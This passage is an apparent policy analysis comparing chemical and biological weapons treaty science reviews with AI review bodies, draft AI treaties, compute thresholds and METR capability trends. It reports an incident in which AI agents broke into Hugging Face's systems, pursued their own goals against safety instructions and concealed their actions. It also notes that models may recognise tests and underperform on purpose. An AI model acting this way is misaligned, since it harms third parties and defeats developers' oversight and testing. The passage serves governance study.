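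Delegations also used the science text as leverage. On 18 August Russia withheld agreement from several science paragraphs, including one on the mechanism's officers, until other countries accepted a paragraph elsewhere in the report. It said openly that it would agree to the text it was holding up when others did the same. By 21 August Russia was more flexible, and the Review Group's paragraph on topics went through without objection.

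Linking the mechanisms gives governments that care little about scientific advice something to gain from a deal that includes it. But it also means that every unresolved issue in the report gives someone a reason to hold back the rest. Guthrie mentions that some delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum, such as the Geneva Protocol, would be easier. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so negotiators would not have to balance two mechanisms, but countries that want cooperation would have much less to gain from it.

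### The last session

The Working Group's tenth and final scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened it with a video message urging members to reach consensus that week and give the new mechanisms enough people and resources, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The group had not yet adopted its report that day. The Meeting of States Parties follows from 14 to 16 December and is due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference.

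Guthrie reported before the August session that the vast majority of delegations supported the direction of the talks, and that the recent objections had come from Iran and Russia. Ministers from those two countries had just promised to cooperate more closely on the BWC and in other forums. The August debates showed that the United States could also be an obstacle, since it was alone in its positions on outside donors and on the wording about geography and gender. The percentage of green text is a poor guide to how close members are to agreement, because the few remaining words include the ones they care about most.

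If the report is adopted, the 2027 conference would still have to approve the science body. Governments would then nominate experts, and the Review Group would hold its first meeting. A first yearly report before 2028 therefore seems unlikely. Meyer warned in August that the group might need to write its decisions so that the 2027 conference could put parts of them into effect at once. Otherwise, members might have to wait for the following conference, in 2032.

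If the group fails, the 2027 conference could in principle take up the draft, but it would involve the same governments and the same practice of consensus. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal when he addressed the Working Group on 21 August. He also warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding", as both the United Nations and CBW Events recorded. Guthrie doubts that many members would pay for another four years of talks that might not produce an agreement.

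## AI review bodies and draft AI agreements compared with the two treaties

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI, and within 17 months it had appointed the 40 members. BWC members have discussed a science body since 1980 but still do not have one. The AI panel was easier to create partly because it does not serve a treaty. Its findings cannot lead to new inspections or a longer list of restricted items, so governments had less to fear from it. Researchers have drafted AI agreements that would give such findings legal consequences, and at least one draft takes principles from the CWC.

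### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set the mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) in an August 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must write one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may add shorter "thematic briefs" when they see a need. The reports must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the Panel may explain what the evidence shows but not tell governments what to do. The Panel works from existing research, and the resolution gives it no power to order tests or demand documents.

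People could apply through an open call, and governments could nominate candidates. The Inquirer reports that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The Secretary-General chose 40, with no more than two from any country or employer, and the General Assembly appointed them. The members include two Americans, two Chinese, a Russian and an Iranian. Minkara, of the United Nations Information Center in Washington, says they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations.

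The United States objected to the appointments. Its representative said that the selection had not been transparent and that the country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The Assembly approved the appointments by a vote in February 2026. At a BWC review conference, where members decide by consensus, the same objection could have blocked all of them. Voting avoided this, but the Panel now has to study an AI industry centred in the United States, whose government opposed its appointment.

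Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so throughout their terms. This is stricter than the BWC paragraph on conflicts of interest that Russia wanted to delete in August 2026. Yet neither Russia nor any other country insisted on a vote when the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution. Governments may have found the rule easier to accept for a panel that has no say over weapons.

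The Panel depends on donors, as the OPCW's working groups do. In the resolution, the Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported the first report, and the Panel's secretariat acknowledged that the work could not have gone ahead without them. The Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference at its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027, although the current members' terms run until February 2029.

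#### The report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting at which the Panel must present its work. The report's central warning, according to its web page, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do.

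One reason is that outsiders have trouble measuring those systems. The report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explains that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products. Some disclosures are compulsory, but government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share. The tests are also becoming less reliable, because a model may have memorised the answers during training or may recognise a test and underperform on dangerous tasks. Independent assessors check safety claims in the drug and aircraft industries, whereas assurance in AI depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

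The OPCW's Board had a similar problem with the Novichoks, because governments kept what they knew secret. With AI, companies hold most of the secrets. By one count that the Panel cites, they produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025. Many governments would therefore have nothing to share in response to an appeal for information like the one the OPCW's Director-General made in 2018.

The Panel goes beyond description in its report when it calls regular dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists "critical" and a UN platform "one promising option" for hosting it. A government that opposed UN talks on AI could fairly read this as a recommendation.

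The report represents the members' "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it. One expert therefore cannot block a finding, which avoids another difficulty that has held up the BWC negotiators. However, the report does not show which findings some of the 40 members doubted.

The resolution limits the Panel to the non-military domain, so military uses of AI in chemistry and biology fall outside its mandate. The Panel examined whether AI could help terrorists and other non-state groups to misuse the two sciences. It reported that AI is gradually lowering the expertise they would need, but that the extent of the danger is still poorly understood. The OPCW's Board can study how a state might use AI to design a chemical weapon, but no standing international body has the equivalent task for biological weapons, and none will unless BWC members create their mechanism.

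#### A brief on one incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), identifies two lessons. The immediate one is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

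The brief does not predict a severe loss of control. It appeared within months of the incident and did not need UN approval. The OPCW's Board also acted quickly after the Salisbury poisoning, but at the Director-General's request, whereas the Panel chose its subject and published the brief itself.

Two days later the Panel's co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, went much further than the Panel is allowed to. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called uncontrolled AI an unprecedented threat and urged the Council to act at once. Experts who serve in a personal capacity can speak freely, but a government that dislikes such a speech may trust the Panel's next report less. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*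 that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, but governments use only advice that takes account of political realities. An institution that stops balancing the two loses its authority, in his view.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs an older effort, the International AI Safety Report. Governments started it at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the first edition appeared in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. More than 30 people wrote it, with a secretariat from the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

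More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to an advisory group. The countries named in the report include China, India and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. The advisers give only technical comments, and the writers decide what to do with them. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed a draft. Company review lets people with inside knowledge correct mistakes, but it does not oblige a company to reveal anything.

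The Safety Report summarises research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers can manage those risks. It makes no policy recommendations. The team also publishes updates between editions. The *Second Key Update* of November 2025, for example, covered technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, 2025).

The second edition has a chapter on biological and chemical risks. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. This is the kind of finding a BWC science body would need. At present, a BWC member would have to bring it to Geneva on its own initiative.

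The Safety Report and the Panel both describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may be too late if they wait for proof. Their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent sources would be, because they share a chair and some experts, and the Panel cites the Safety Report on this point.

### The four bodies compared

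| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report | OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | Draft BWC mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | A chair leads the writers; governments and international organisations nominate advisers | The Director-General, from governments' nominees | Each government names one expert to the Review Group; the review conference appoints the Reporting Committee of 25 |
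| How often they report | Yearly, with extra briefs | Two editions, 13 months apart, with updates between them | After each yearly session, and for each review conference | Yearly, with a compilation for each review conference |
| May they recommend? | No | No | Yes | Yes, as advice only |
| Access to evidence | Existing research, including what companies publish | Existing research and reviewers' comments | Published research, briefings, and what OPCW staff and governments share | Published research, and what experts and governments contribute |
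| Treaty decision their findings feed | None; they inform the Global Dialogue | None | Changes to the schedules and decisions of the Conference, if a member state proposes them | Additional understandings and other decisions of the review conference |

None of the four bodies can compel anyone to hand over evidence, but the OPCW's Board has an advantage because it advises an organisation whose inspectors visit factories and collect samples. Neither AI body has the support of inspectors. If a company tells the Panel that a model is safe, the Panel can only compare the claim with published research.

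The last row of the table matters most for anyone copying these arrangements. When the Board gave its advice on Novichoks, the CWC already had a procedure for acting on it. If the Panel reported an equally urgent finding about AI, governments would first have to agree on what kind of rule they wanted and who could adopt it. The closest the Panel's mandate comes to a decision is in 2027, when the chairs of the second Global Dialogue will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. BWC members set almost the same aim for their yearly meetings from 2003, with little result.

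The ban on recommendations may matter less than it appears to, since even the Board's recommendations can go years without action. Allowing the Panel to make recommendations would probably add little to its influence, because there is no procedure for changing a rule.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has asked governments to fill part of this gap. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he called for a multilateral framework within a year to manage the risks of AI, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to see the idea through.

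### Draft agreements

Researchers have gone further than the UN by drafting AI treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of these proposals, explains that they typically set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and regulate any AI system above it. Some national laws already use such thresholds, but the proposed treaties generally set lower ones.

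Miotti and Wasil drafted an early AI agreement, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which would stop dangerous AI development worldwide. They took some of its principles from the CWC, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and an earlier proposal for an AI treaty.

A compute cap nevertheless differs from most of the CWC's numerical thresholds, which only determine what a member must declare. Exceeding the cap is itself a violation, so a cap set at the wrong level bans too much or too little.

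The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against building AI far more capable than people, produced a longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). This draft also sets its limits in computing operations. It uses them as a proxy for danger because they are relatively easy to define and measure, whereas nobody can confidently predict what a new AI system will be able to do before someone trains it.

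The draft makes up for the weaknesses of a fixed threshold in two ways. It has a technical body that follows trends in AI and can adjust the thresholds. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which would otherwise let developers build more capable systems without exceeding the thresholds.

The draft treats existing models separately. Developers have released many of them for anyone to download, and no treaty could recall every copy from the thousands of people who have them. The draft would therefore let people keep using these models but forbid them to modify one with more than 10²³ operations of further training. The CWC, by contrast, required its members to destroy their existing chemical weapons.

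The draft most resembles the CWC in having experts update a technical list while the treaty's main text stays the same. But its technical body would have more power than the OPCW's Board, which can only advise. The draft's notes also mention an older precedent, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which listed by name the warships each country had to scrap. Such a list suits objects that take years to build and are hard to hide, but a list of AI models would be out of date much sooner.

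### One AI rule written in two ways

The difference between a list and a general purpose criterion is easiest to see if the same imaginary treaty uses each in turn. Here are two versions of its main rule, with an invented number in the first:

- Fixed number: nobody may train an AI model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations unless the treaty's organisation gives permission.
- General purpose criterion: nobody may develop, keep, transfer or run an AI system except for a permitted purpose, and only if its abilities, safeguards and scale of use fit that purpose.

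The permitted purposes could be much the same as in the CWC: industry, research, medicine, and protection against attack. The second condition needs new wording, because the CWC's reference to types and quantities means little for software. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so an inspector would learn very little from the number of copies a company stores. The inspector would learn more from how many copies the company runs at once and who has access to them.

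| Development | Fixed number | General purpose criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains an office assistant with 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Caught, though it may be harmless | Allowed, if the safeguards fit |
| A rival finds a better method and builds an equally capable assistant with 5 × 10²⁴ | Missed | Treated like the first assistant |
| An army downloads a free model and uses 10²² operations of further training to adapt it for attacks on power stations | Missed | Banned |
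| A criminal group runs 10,000 copies of an ordinary model to defraud people | Missed, because nobody trained anything | Banned |
| A vaccine institute and a secret weapons programme each train the same small model to design viruses | Both missed | Institute allowed if it controls access; weapons programme banned |
| A company's agents, built for ordinary programming, break into another firm's computers against instructions | Caught only if their training exceeded the limit | Unclear |

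The fixed number measures size and almost nothing else. A drafter could close some of the gaps by counting more kinds of computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* records a disagreement about whether a threshold should count only a model's initial training, or also later training and the computing power used to run it. A broader count might cover the army, and it might cover the criminals if they ran enough copies. It would not cover the rival company, which used less computing power in total, or the small model that designs viruses.

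The criterion handles most of these cases because it is based on the system's purpose. It also covers a model before anyone runs it, since the rule applies to developing and keeping a model as well as using it. This avoids the difficulty that computer files pose under the BWC.

The last row is harder, and it resembles the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face. A toxic chemical has no aims, so it makes sense for the CWC to judge a stock by its holder's purpose. An AI agent can act against its developer's wishes, and the developer could still truthfully tell an inspector that the purpose was permitted. The developer would have broken the rule only if the agent's abilities went beyond its safeguards, which is very hard to establish beforehand if models can recognise when they are being tested. A crude limit on size may work better for this kind of danger than a careful rule about purpose, because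 the limit applies regardless of intent.

The criterion is also much harder to enforce than a compute limit. Checking a compute limit requires records of how many chips a developer used and for how long, while checking the criterion requires evidence about abilities and intentions, most of which the developer holds. Governments could also disagree in good faith about what fits a purpose, as CWC members did for years over chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

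The CWC uses both a criterion and a number. An AI treaty on this pattern would put the criterion in its main text and the number in an annex. Crossing the number would trigger a declaration and perhaps an inspection. The maker of the harmless office assistant would then have to complete some paperwork but would not need permission. The army's adapted model would be illegal even though it was far below the number. *International Agreements on AI Safety* similarly describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for finding models that may be risky.

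### Updating the number

Suppose governments chose 10²⁵ because it took that many operations to train a model that could break into a well-defended computer network without help. Suppose also that better methods divide the number of operations needed by six every year, a rate assumed only for this example.

After about three and a half months, developers can reach the same ability with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and no longer have to declare it. A member state proposes lowering the threshold to 6 × 10²⁴, using a copy of the CWC's simplified procedure for changing an annex. The number of operations needed t days after the proposal is 6 × 10²⁴ ÷ 6^(t/365).

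| Day | Step | Operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A member proposes a threshold of 6 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 90 | The executive council recommends the change | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 180 | The period for objections ends and none has arrived | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 360 | The new threshold takes effect | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |

The threshold is therefore about six times too high when it takes effect, even though nobody objected and every step met its deadline. If one member had objected and the change had taken 600 days, as the joint proposal on Novichoks did, the threshold would have been about 19 times too high.

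The member could forecast the threshold needed on day 360 and propose 10²⁴ at the start. If the forecast was good, that number would be right on day 360 but twice too high again less than five months later. Governments would have to start a new change before finishing the last one. As the threshold fell, it would also cover more ordinary developers, much as counting fermentation as synthesis would have brought breweries under the CWC. Many of these developers would build nothing dangerous, and their governments would come under pressure to vote against the next reduction.

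Half of the 360-day delay is the wait between approval and entry into force. An AI treaty could reduce this wait to a few weeks, since a developer needs less time to file a declaration than a chemical plant needs to prepare for inspectors. The annex could also contain a formula that lowers the number every month unless members vote to stop it. This would be quick, but the formula would set the wrong number if progress slowed or suddenly accelerated.

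The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft instead has its technical body adjust the thresholds. This could be the fastest method, because the experts who notice a change can act on it. It would also give governments a stronger reason to nominate loyal experts than they have at the OPCW. One compromise would let the experts' new threshold take effect at once but give governments 90 days to overturn it by a two-thirds vote. No single country could then delay an urgent change, and the experts would know that a threshold most governments thought unreasonable would not last.

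## How far the model suits a technology that changes as fast as AI

Proposals to copy the chemical and biological treaties for AI rest on an argument with three premises, though few of its supporters set it out in full:

1. A broad ban can outlast the science of its day, but someone has to interpret it as new cases appear.
2. Independent experts can supply that interpretation.
3. Governments will act on what the experts tell them.

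*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the CWC and the OPCW among the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a more pessimistic lesson from the BWC, arguing that its members never agreed on verification because biology involves so many governments and companies, research skills have spread around the world, and most of the technology also has peaceful uses. Military AI is probably even harder to verify, since inspectors cannot see software and developers change it quickly. This is a strong objection to enforcing AI rules through inspections, but a weaker one to a body that only assesses the science, so each premise needs to be tested separately.

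### A ban to interpret

The BWC and the CWC each began with a ban, and their science reviews exist to keep it up to date. AI has no agreed ban. The UN's scientific panel on AI serves no treaty, and the AI agreements that researchers have drafted are only proposals. If the OPCW's scientists reported that a compound was lethal, lawyers could say the same day that stockpiling it for war was illegal. But no treaty would determine whether a company may train or sell a model that could break into a power station's computers, even if experts had reported the danger.

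Delay also does more harm with AI because there is no comparable ban. The long delay in listing the Novichoks deprived CWC members of declarations and inspections, but the ban still applied to these agents. No such ban covers a new AI capability until governments write one.

Shared assessment can come before a ban, and the climate precedent seems good enough to answer the claim that review without a ban is pointless. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, four years before they adopted the UN's framework convention on climate change. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that the IPCC has since produced six major reports, about one every five years, each closely tied to international climate policy. An AI body could likewise give negotiators a common account of the dangers, and perhaps help them work out which uses of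 AI they would be willing to ban. The precedent is less reassuring about timing, because the climate changes over decades and a report stays usable while diplomats argue.

Governments have also banned at least one new kind of weapon early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for its aim of stopping a threat from ever existing. But that protocol covers lasers designed specifically to blind people, which have hardly any peaceful use. By contrast, the research that might lead to superintelligence also produces AI assistants for office work and drug discovery software.

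Until governments agree on a ban, experts can interpret narrower rules, such as the safety policies that several AI companies have published. These policies set definite thresholds that trigger extra precautions, and outside reviewers have begun to judge whether a company has reached one. However, a company can rewrite its own policy, which it could not do with a treaty.

### How much changes between two reports

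Expert advice is useful only if it is still roughly true when governments read it. The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

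At that rate, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. It would double 12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.3 times in a year and 60 ÷ 3.6 = 16.7 times in the five years between review conferences. The table gives the results, along with those for slightly different rates and for METR's older estimate of a seven-month doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
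| 3.6 months | 10 times | 104,000 times |
| 10 per cent shorter (3.24 months) | 13 times | 376,000 times |
| 10 per cent longer (3.96 months) | 8 times | 36,000 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 380 times |

Reports also start to go out of date before anyone reads them. The OPCW's working group on AI held its last formal meeting about eight months before the Board was due to consider its findings. At the current rate, AI systems' time horizons would grow almost fivefold over that period.

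Nobody should take the five-year figure as a forecast. Multiplying 27 hours by 104,000 gives 2.8 million hours, or about 1,400 years of full-time work for one person. METR could not measure a time horizon that long, because it could not time anybody on such a task. Small errors in the doubling time also grow large over five years. A blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. An error of that size matters little for next year's report, but the table shows that the five-year figure is ten times larger if the doubling time is 10 per cent shorter than if it is 10 per cent longer.

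The same reanalysis found that the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is only 1.2 doublings, so an error of this size would shift the date at which a model reached a given level by a little over four months.

The pace could change, and it has been hard to forecast. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure works out at the same rate, so the slowdown had not yet come. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours and the guess already looked much too low, as Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the uncertainty range for that 12-hour estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR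 has since moved to harder tasks, so it is still difficult to say how wrong the guess was.

A treaty body would worry more about what time horizons do not measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks in its tests are self-contained and have clear measures of success, unlike most jobs. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

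Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time was 33 times the length at OpenAI and 41 times the length at Google. Naam also found the gap widening, which means that practical ability is growing more slowly than the benchmark and that reviewers have more time than the first row of the table implies. If the gap stayed at 33 times, practical ability would grow as fast as the benchmark but lag it by five doublings, or a year and a half.

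Even so, a five-year cycle looks far too slow for measuring capabilities, since the slowest rate in the table still gives 380-fold growth over that period. A yearly report is harder to judge, because some findings age much faster than others. The observation that companies design most of their own safety tests may stay true for years, but an estimate of how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory could be out of date by the next meeting.

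### Evidence that companies keep to themselves

The speed of AI development would matter less if outsiders could follow the work as it happened. Chemists publish much of what they discover, so the OPCW's Board can learn about most advances from journals and visiting speakers, though not about the Novichoks. AI companies leave many of their most important results unpublished, and they can use a model internally before anyone outside has tested it.

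METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example so far of what a reviewer can learn with a company's help, and of how little it may then be able to share. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on computing power, staffing and test scores. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

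METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected them, and it added a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating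 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further, which is probably the part a government would most want when making plans.

The private evidence also changed the answer. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress had jumped once but otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models made that argument untenable. A panel that works only from published research could therefore reach the wrong conclusion even if its method is sound.

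Anthropic's own statements differed in a similar way between the public and private versions of its August risk report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, it added that a speed-up of more than a factor of two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

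Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight. If the details helped rivals build more capable systems sooner, publishing them would add to the danger that METR was trying to measure. But a company that decides what is too sensitive to publish also has a commercial interest in the decision, and no independent party ruled on whether each redaction was necessary.

Outsiders can sometimes see private evidence. METR, for example, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But these reviews depend on the companies' cooperation, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little agreement on how outside assessors should work, what they should examine or how they should disclose the results. By contrast, a chemical company in a CWC member state cannot choose its inspectors or refuse a routine inspection because the findings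 might embarrass it.

### Agreeing that AI has crossed a threshold

Even if experts get their evidence in time, they still have to agree on what it means, which can be hard. Suppose a treaty required extra safeguards once AI had doubled the pace of a company's research. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.9 from Anthropic's test scores, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. One expert could say that the company had not crossed the line because the best estimate was below two, while another could say that the safeguards should apply because nobody could rule out a figure above two. They would accept the same data but disagree about who has to prove what, which governments could settle in advance.

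In its second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further and wrote that, on her reading of the evidence and the company's policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The company made this decision itself, five days after METR published, and no international body took part.

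A body that works by consensus might have struggled to produce METR's assessment. The OPCW's Board has 25 members, as would the planned BWC committee. If each of 25 experts independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a finding, all 25 would accept it only 28 per cent of the time (0.95²⁵). If 17 votes were enough, the finding would almost certainly pass. Real experts are not independent, because they persuade one another, which makes agreement more likely, but a government can also pressure the expert it nominated. Brinsa reports that "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment supported its main estimate, which suggests that strict consensus might have delayed even this small team.

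A group that needs everyone's agreement can also soften its wording to get it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which summarises an expert workshop, warns that the need for consensus has exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. An AI body would face similar pressure from governments and from large companies.

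The one real advantage of consensus is that a government cannot easily disown a finding that its own expert accepted. A consensus body could probably declare a threshold crossed after an obvious disaster, but an early warning has to come while the evidence is still mixed, when consensus is most likely to fail. It would be safer to let each expert publish an estimate and have governments decide in advance what will happen if, say, the median passes the threshold.

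Governments might still refuse to make such a commitment. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects countries to resist a council of experts whose verdict controls the rules, because the experts might be more cautious than the governments, or less. The countries best able to restrain AI companies are also those that profit most from them. On chemical weapons, governments took decades to act even on subjects with little commercial value, which gives little reason for optimism about the third premise.

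National governments may be quicker than treaty bodies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, METR investigated the agents' behaviour, and its president gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September. The senators did not need any other country's consent to receive it. But they could legislate only for companies within reach of American law, so a rival elsewhere could carry on as before.

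### Starting a review outside the calendar

A standing monitor would address the problem of speed most directly. Its permanent staff would test new models as they appeared and publish a few indicators every month. METR already does part of this work, and it is demanding. Testing one model typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. By May 2026 its tasks had become too easy to give reliable measurements above 16 hours, and it needed harder ones.

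The work is also expensive. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, nearly 180 times the yearly cost that UNIDIR's researchers estimated for a hybrid BWC science body. The money will pay for much besides monitoring and may cover several years, but even a monitor with a tenth of that funding would cost far more than anything BWC members have discussed for science review.

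Experts could report whenever events require it, as the UN's panel did with its brief on the Hugging Face incident. They could also tie the timing of their reports to progress in the technology rather than rely on judgement alone. For example, they might have to send governments a new report each time the leading time horizon had doubled twice. That would be every seven months at the present rate, or every 14 months if progress slowed to METR's older rate. But the timing would then depend on one imperfect number, which companies could influence by training models for the tests or by keeping their best models private. Busy ministries might also learn to ignore frequent alerts.

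A report has little effect if no meeting takes it up. Under Article VIII of the CWC, any member can obtain a special session of the Conference if a third of the members (65 of 193) support the request, and the session must normally begin within 30 days. An AI treaty could require the support of fewer countries, and could also let nine members of a 25-member expert committee call a session. Some governments would use this right to embarrass rivals, and small delegations would struggle to attend every meeting. Limiting any group of countries to, say, two such meetings a year would reduce these problems but might block a justified third request.

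Expert review of AI would help only if the experts had evidence to work from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors see a company's computing records, incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, through secure channels and with legal safeguards. The CWC offers some precedent in its annex on protecting the confidential information that inspectors collect. An AI treaty could also let an independent official, instead of the company, decide which findings to withhold from the public. Governments could then read a fuller version in confidence.

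An organisation with access to several companies' secrets is an attractive target for spies. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Software that lets an evaluator test a model while both sides keep their secrets is still immature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but so far only on small models outside commercial use. A treaty would also need member states to compel unwilling companies to grant access. Mowshowitz supports a call for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. That would work for US legislators, but it would not entitle anyone abroad to see the evidence.

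Provisional measures could give governments time to study the evidence. A restriction would take effect immediately after a vote and lapse after a fixed period unless members confirmed it. Finke considers fixed time limits in the related case of a cap on training compute and finds them easy to verify and familiar from earlier treaties. But companies could spend the period preparing to race ahead on the day it ends, and lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure. A restriction prompted by a false alarm would also delay useful work for months.

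Suppose that a monitor receives a new model on day 0 and finds on day 14 that it has passed an agreed warning level. Nine experts call a meeting on day 21, and governments meet on day 51. They vote by a two-thirds majority to require companies, for 180 days, to notify the treaty's organisation before training any more capable model. At METR's rate, time horizons would have grown by about 40 per cent between the test and the vote, compared with up to tenfold under a yearly calendar. By day 231, when the measure expired, they would have grown more than fourfold, and governments would have to decide whether the original warning level still made sense.

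The voting rule matters most at that second decision. If confirmation needed consensus, a government that had lost the first vote could wait 180 days and object, and the measure would lapse. A two-thirds vote would prevent this, but a country outvoted twice might leave the treaty. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice for withdrawal, which is only slightly longer than one doubling period.
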